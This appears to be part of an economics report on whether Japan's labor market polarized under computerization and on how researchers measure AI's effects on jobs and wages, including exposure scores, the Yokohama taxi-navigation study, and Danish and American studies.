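Kobayashi and Yamamoto found that task premiums, the differences in pay associated with different types of task, were stable from 2005 to 2016. If computers had sharply reduced demand for routine work, pay for routine tasks should have fallen relative to pay for other tasks. Analytical and interactive work was expanding in those years, so the number of people able to do it may have grown about as fast as demand. Premiums would also have been stable if demand had hardly changed.

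The same ambiguity affects Kawaguchi and Mori's prediction that the price of skill would rise once growth in the supply of skilled workers slowed. A 2024 discussion paper (24-E-046) from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry finds that both wage inequality and the college wage gap shrank over 40 years. This may not contradict the prediction, which depended on slower supply growth, because supply probably kept growing. Even when college attendance stalls among young people, the workforce becomes better educated as older people retire, because far fewer of them went to college.

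Under that defense, a rising premium would confirm the model and a falling one would only mean that supply grew faster than expected, so wages alone could never count as evidence against it. A fair test would need a measure of demand that does not come from wages. Kawaguchi and Mori's more specific prediction, that the premium would rise among workers over 50, is easier to check. It concerns people born in the 1960s, who reached 50 during the 2010s. Checking it requires the premium for that age group in that decade, which a 40-year trend for all workers does not provide.

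### Why Japan differed from the United States

The answer to whether Japan polarized depends on the kind of polarization.

- **Task polarization:** Japan had it if care and health work counts as low-skilled manual work. On the measure closest to the American one, the task mix moved upward instead. The growth in analytical and interactive tasks is well established in either case.
- **Job polarization:** Japan did not have it between 2007 and 2017. For earlier decades the question is open.
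- **Wage polarization:** There is no good evidence for it. Stable task premiums count against it, but they are an indirect test, because pay can spread out among people who do the same tasks.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the contrast with the United States, but most remain untested. The main exception is the supply of graduates. Kawaguchi and Mori estimated its effect on the college premium, but that effect doesn't explain the lack of growth in low-paid jobs.

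Sano points to another kind of labor supply to explain this. Immigrants filled many of the new low-paid service jobs in the United States, while Japan had little immigration and a growing number of educated women entering work. The highest pay group grew by 1.48 points, and women account for 1.16 of those points, mostly women with degrees. These figures show who filled the better jobs, but not whether those jobs would have gone unfilled, or more low-paid jobs would have appeared, if fewer educated women had been available.

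Sano also credits Japan's employment protection and wage bargaining with holding back low-paid service work, but the study does not test this. The protection mainly covers regular employees, and non-regular employment was growing fast. The share of non-regular workers rose in 12 of the 15 occupations that expanded most. Asano and colleagues describe how protection for regular employees can coexist with growth in non-regular work. Firms that had promised long careers to their regular staff were reluctant to break those promises when the economy stagnated, so they kept those staff and brought fewer newcomers into long-term jobs. This could have slowed the disappearance of routine occupations, but Asano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the cause they propose, a falling return to skills specific to one firm.

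Another possibility is that Japanese firms computerized more slowly. Ikenaga and Kambayashi describe a more gradual move to IT than in the United States, and the 2021 version of Komatsu and Mugiyama's study is consistent with this. It shows that between 1990 and 2015, Japanese employment shifted toward occupations that need analytical and caring skills, but not toward those that need computer, creative or management skills, all of which grew strongly in the United States. This is a correlation between two countries, and it could equally mean that Japanese workers used computers without changing occupation.

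Reassignment within the firm, the last of these possibilities, may be the most important. It is also the hardest to assess, because Komatsu and Mugiyama's scores stay fixed within each occupation. Duties changed within existing jobs in Chuma and Kawaguchi's workshops, but for contingent workers, and this explanation concerns long-term staff. In Britain, where surveys ask individual workers what they do, Akçomak, Kok and Rojas-Romagosa (2016) found that tasks changed about as much within occupations as through movement between them, according to Komatsu and Mugiyama. Japan has no comparable series. The government plans to repeat the surveys behind the Japanese O-NET, which would allow comparisons of the same occupation at two dates, but only for changes since the first round in 2018.

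## From measuring computers to measuring AI

Economists now study AI with many of the methods they developed for computers. In *AI and Employment*, an October 2025 article for the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Kawaguchi divides this research into three kinds. Some researchers score occupations by how much AI could do or assist with their tasks. Others compare workers within a single occupation who do and don't use AI. A third group looks for effects on employment, working hours and wages across the economy.

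### Exposure scores

AI exposure scores extend the task scores of the computer era. Researchers again start from an occupational database, but now they ask whether AI could do each task or speed it up. Experts or an AI model supply the ratings. If $e_k$ is the rating of task $k$ and $w_{ok}$ is that task's share of the work in occupation $o$, the occupation's score is

$$E_o=\sum_k w_{ok}e_k.$$

Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks and a chatbot could speed up four of them. If those four are rated one and the rest zero, the clerk's score is 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues' widely used American index (2024) also runs from zero to one. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) applied it to knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and information, where most workers are in occupations that score around 0.55.

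Kawaguchi warns against reading such scores as forecasts. The best-known study of this kind, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, concluded that AI and other machines would replace 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years. No job losses on that scale followed, and Kawaguchi argues that a job does not disappear just because a machine could technically do it. These scores leave out what the technology costs, whether employers adopt it and how customers respond. According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, even full automation of a task can raise pay and hiring in an occupation. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall and on how many tasks the job contains.

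The newer scores also depart from the old idea of routine work, because machine learning does not need written rules. An experienced taxi driver may sense where the next passenger will be without being able to explain how, but software can learn the same pattern from driving records. The Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed occupations, and construction laborers and nursing aides among the least. Analytical work, which computers were expected to make more valuable in the 2003 account, is therefore now among the work most exposed to AI, while flexible physical work is still hard to automate.

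Exposure scores can also differ, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that results can depend on which measure a researcher chooses. Some measures are based on what AI could do, and others on what people use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine the two in a measure they call observed exposure, which gives more weight to uses in which AI does the task itself. Usage data are also biased, because one company's chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers.

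Use also varies widely among workers with similar exposure. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark. About 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers had done nothing to promote them, compared with 28% where employers encouraged their use, supplied the tools and provided training.

An occupational score also hides differences in the work done by people in the same occupation. *Who Can Work from Home?* (Kawaguchi and Motegi, 2021) used a national survey in Japan in which 24,728 employees described their jobs as of December 2019. Each person moved a slider to show what percentage of their work was routine, and did the same for manual and interactive work. The survey's 45 occupation codes explained only about a tenth of the variation in routine work, slightly less of the variation in interactive work,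 and more than two fifths of the variation in manual work. The routine share had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points among all workers and about 27 among workers in the same occupation.

Some of this variation is probably noise. People may interpret "routine" differently, and finer occupation codes would explain more of the variation. But the answers also predicted who worked remotely. Within the same industry and occupation, employees who reported more routine jobs were less likely to do so, a difference that a score based on occupational averages would miss.

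The equivalent approach for AI is to combine ratings of what AI can do with workers' own accounts of their tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) does this for Britain, using surveys that ask workers how important various tasks are in their jobs. Two people in the same occupation get different scores if their work differs, though the scores still measure only potential use of AI.

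### Taxi drivers and other single occupations

Comparing users with non-users in one occupation shows how a technology changes people's work. Researchers also tried this with computers, for example by following the same American factories over time or surveying Japanese workshops, but they struggled to separate the effect of computers from the effect of whatever had led a firm to buy them.

In an early AI study of this kind, *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) examined AI Navi, which predicts demand for taxis and suggests routes where an empty taxi is likely to find a passenger. Its developer offered it free to about 500 drivers in Yokohama in December 2019. Drivers could switch it on and off as they liked. The data cover 62,309 searches for passengers.

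A simple comparison makes the tool look harmful. Searches lasted 15.6 minutes on average with the tool on and 11.7 minutes with it off, because drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared each driver's searches with and without the tool, adjusting for the city ward and for the date and hour. In simplified form, their model is

$$\ln(\text{search time})=\alpha\,\text{AI}+\text{driver}+\text{ward}+\text{date and hour}+\varepsilon.$$

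Each named term accounts for an average difference, such as one driver's usual speed at finding passengers. The remaining difference, $\alpha$, is the effect of the tool, which they estimate shortens the search by 5.1%. This assumes that, after these adjustments, drivers turned the tool on more or less at random. As a check, they used the previous passenger's destination, which the driver does not choose, because drivers turned the tool on sooner in unfamiliar areas. This method gave a similar estimate, 4.7%.

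They measured skill by how quickly each driver had found passengers in the two months before the trial. The tool shortened searches by about 7% for the least skilled third of drivers and 6% for the middle third, with no significant effect for the top third. This narrowed the productivity gap between the top and bottom thirds by about 14%. Skilled drivers followed the suggested routes about as often as the others, so they had not simply ignored the advice. Much of the gap remained because finding passengers takes other skills too, such as stopping at the front of the line at a red light, where people can see the taxi.

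The benefit to an individual driver was small. The tool saved less skilled drivers just under a minute per search, which may be why 61% of all drivers never tried it. If every taxi in Yokohama used the tool, drivers might also compete for the same passengers, an effect that can't be measured by comparing searches with and without it.

In its summary of the study, the University of Tokyo contrasts AI with earlier IT and robots, which it says widened income gaps. That contrast fits the United States better than Japan, where Kawaguchi's research had found little change in the college wage premium.

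Kawaguchi cites two studies of generative AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that it helped weaker writers most, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it mainly helped beginners in customer service. Kawaguchi considers these results natural, because AI learns from good examples and makes what it has learned available to everyone.

This explanation works best when the AI is better than a weak worker but no better than a strong one. Suppose one worker produces 60 units, another produces 90, and an AI tool lets anyone reach 80. The first worker gains 20 units and the second gains nothing, so the gap shrinks from 30 to 10. If the AI could produce 100 units on its own, the gap in skill would matter much less, but the employer would also have less reason to hire either worker.

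AI Navi only made predictions, and the driver still chose a route, drove the taxi and dealt with passengers. An AI agent can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, so it may replace a worker's contribution as well as improve it. The taxi study is therefore better evidence about AI that gives advice than about AI that does most of a job. Kanazawa and colleagues limit their findings to jobs where prediction is a core skill, such as that of a paralegal who searches contracts for unusual clauses, and they accept that self-driving cars could eventually displace taxi drivers.

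Studies of single occupations also cannot show how many people employers will want to hire. A tool that helps beginners could make them more attractive to employers, or it could let a firm do the same work with fewer of them. Kawaguchi expects hiring criteria to change, and suggests in AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* that employers who automate demand forecasting may look for other qualities, such as better communication skills.

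### Effects across the economy

Economy-wide data can show what happens to jobs and pay. In 2025, Kawaguchi discussed two studies that use such data, one from Denmark and one from the United States, and concluded that there were no definite findings on wages yet. New versions of both studies have since appeared.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly government records of pay and hours. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in pay among chatbot users with the change among non-users. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, chatbot use had had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users and people who reported large productivity gains.

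Work did change inside these jobs. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high among users whose employers had promoted it. Many of the new tasks involved checking the AI's output. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Fixed occupational scores like Japan's would not capture these changes.

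The design misses any effect that users and non-users share. If AI lowered pay equally for all accountants, comparing accountants with each other would not reveal it. Makridis and Johnston make a related criticism, and add that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, which could hold wages steady. Humlum and Vestergaard anticipated part of this objection. They found no significant effects in any of the 11 occupations, including those where employers set pay flexibly.

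The American study looks at whole industries, much as Kawaguchi and Mori did when they tested whether industries that bought more computers also hired more graduates. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, use records covering nearly all US employers and score each industry in each state for exposure to AI, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. Output rose by 7% in an industry one standard deviation more exposed. Employment rose by 4% where AI is likely to need human collaboration and did not change significantly where AI can work alone. Kawaguchi described the 2025 version as finding that employment and wages fell where AI can work alone. In their own account of the 2026 results, Makridis and Johnston still report a slight fall in total wages there.

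That account gives a larger rise in output, 10%, and a 4.8% rise in total pay. Since pay is about 60% of output, by its calculation workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. With the 7% figure, the same rise in pay would give workers about 41 cents, so the estimate of how the gains were split depends heavily on which output figure is right.

The timing also raises doubts about the cause. The effects began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But the pandemic was also changing office work in 2021, and many exposed jobs are easy to do from home. Their controls remove shocks to a whole state or industry, but a shock that hit an industry harder in some states than in others could still look like an effect of AI.

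The gains in employment were concentrated in states where workers change jobs often and were close to zero in states with low turnover. If AI creates jobs mainly by drawing people to new employers, the gains may be smaller in Japan, where many regular employees stay with one firm for decades.

Two further American studies differ on wages. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues, with data up to 2025, found that median hourly wages fell by 4.9% in occupations near the top of the exposure scale relative to those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. They looked only at knowledge-intensive industries and controlled for how easily people in each occupation could work from home.

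The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not account for it. Either something other than AI reduced hiring in those occupations, or AI affected hiring even at firms that had not adopted it.

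The Japan AI Index aims to provide comparable evidence for Japan. The University of Tokyo's Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory and the AI companies PKSHA and Anthropic announced the project in June 2026. It is separate from Kawaguchi's research. According to PKSHA, it will combine data on the use of Anthropic's model Claude with official Japanese statistics and the Japanese O-NET. The partners scheduled a first report and dashboard for around autumn 2026.

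According to figures released with the announcement, Japanese use of Claude in computing and mathematical occupations, where AI use is most advanced, was 40% of the American level in February 2026. An exposure score based only on tasks would be much the same for a programmer in Tokyo as for one in California, so it would miss this difference. The project could help to correct this, but it will have to account for people who use other companies' models.

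### Kawaguchi's forecast

Kawaguchi predicts that AI will narrow pay gaps within occupations and widen them between occupations. He bases the first prediction on research such as the taxi study. He bases the second on the idea that highly specialized occupations are also highly exposed to AI, which should make their workers more productive and better paid. He thinks the second effect will probably be larger, because differences between occupations explain much of overall wage inequality.

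The variance of log wages, which Yamada and Kawaguchi split by education, experience and tenure, also splits by occupation into these two parts:

$$V=\sum_o s_o\sigma_o^2+\sum_o s_o(\bar w_o-\bar w)^2.$$

Here $s_o$ is an occupation's share of workers, $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance of log wages within it, $\bar w_o$ is its average log wage and $\bar w$ is the average across all workers. The table uses invented numbers to show how the forecast could turn out.

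| Case | Within occupations | Between occupations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.300 |
| Within falls 10%, between rises 20% | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.306 |
| Same changes, but starting from 0.225 within and 0.075 between | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.293 |
| Within falls 10%, between also falls 10% | 0.162 | 0.108 | 0.270 |

In the second row, inequality rises slightly, as Kawaguchi forecasts. The gaps between occupations must grow by more than 15% here to outweigh a 10% fall in the gaps within them. If occupations explain only a quarter of inequality at the start, as in the third row, the same percentage changes reduce overall inequality. Kawaguchi gives no figure for the share that occupations explain, and it may be fairly low in Japan, where pay also depends heavily on age, contract and employer.

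This also weakens the link between productivity and pay within an occupation. Taxi firms in Yokohama usually pay drivers between 45% and 60% of the fares they collect, so a driver who finds passengers faster should soon earn more. An office worker whose salary depends on years of service may become much more productive without a change in pay. The American wage data also suggest the opposite of the forecast. Azar and colleagues found that by 2026, greater exposure had lowered starting pay by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no significant effect in senior positions, which would widen the pay gap between junior and senior staff in exposed occupations.

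Only some of the workers who are highly exposed to AI are highly paid specialists. Kawaguchi cites International Labour Organization figures that show office workers as the most exposed group. In Japan, general-purpose and accountancy clerks are in the middle of the pay range, so a raise for them would do little to widen the pay gaps between occupations.

It is even less certain that AI will complement specialists instead of replacing them. Makridis and Johnston's findings support Kawaguchi, since wages in exposed industries rose by 1.4% for college graduates and by less than 0.5% for other workers. Azar and colleagues, however, found falling wages, which suggests that AI may be starting to reverse the pattern of skill-biased technological change. If pay falls in well-paid specialist occupations, the outcome would look more like the last row of the table.

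The forecast also leaves out the supply of workers, which was central to Kawaguchi's explanation of Japan's stable college premium. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did tended to enter better-paid ones. So far they are too few to affect average earnings. But if AI makes specialized work easier to enter, more people could compete for it, and its pay might not rise even if demand does.
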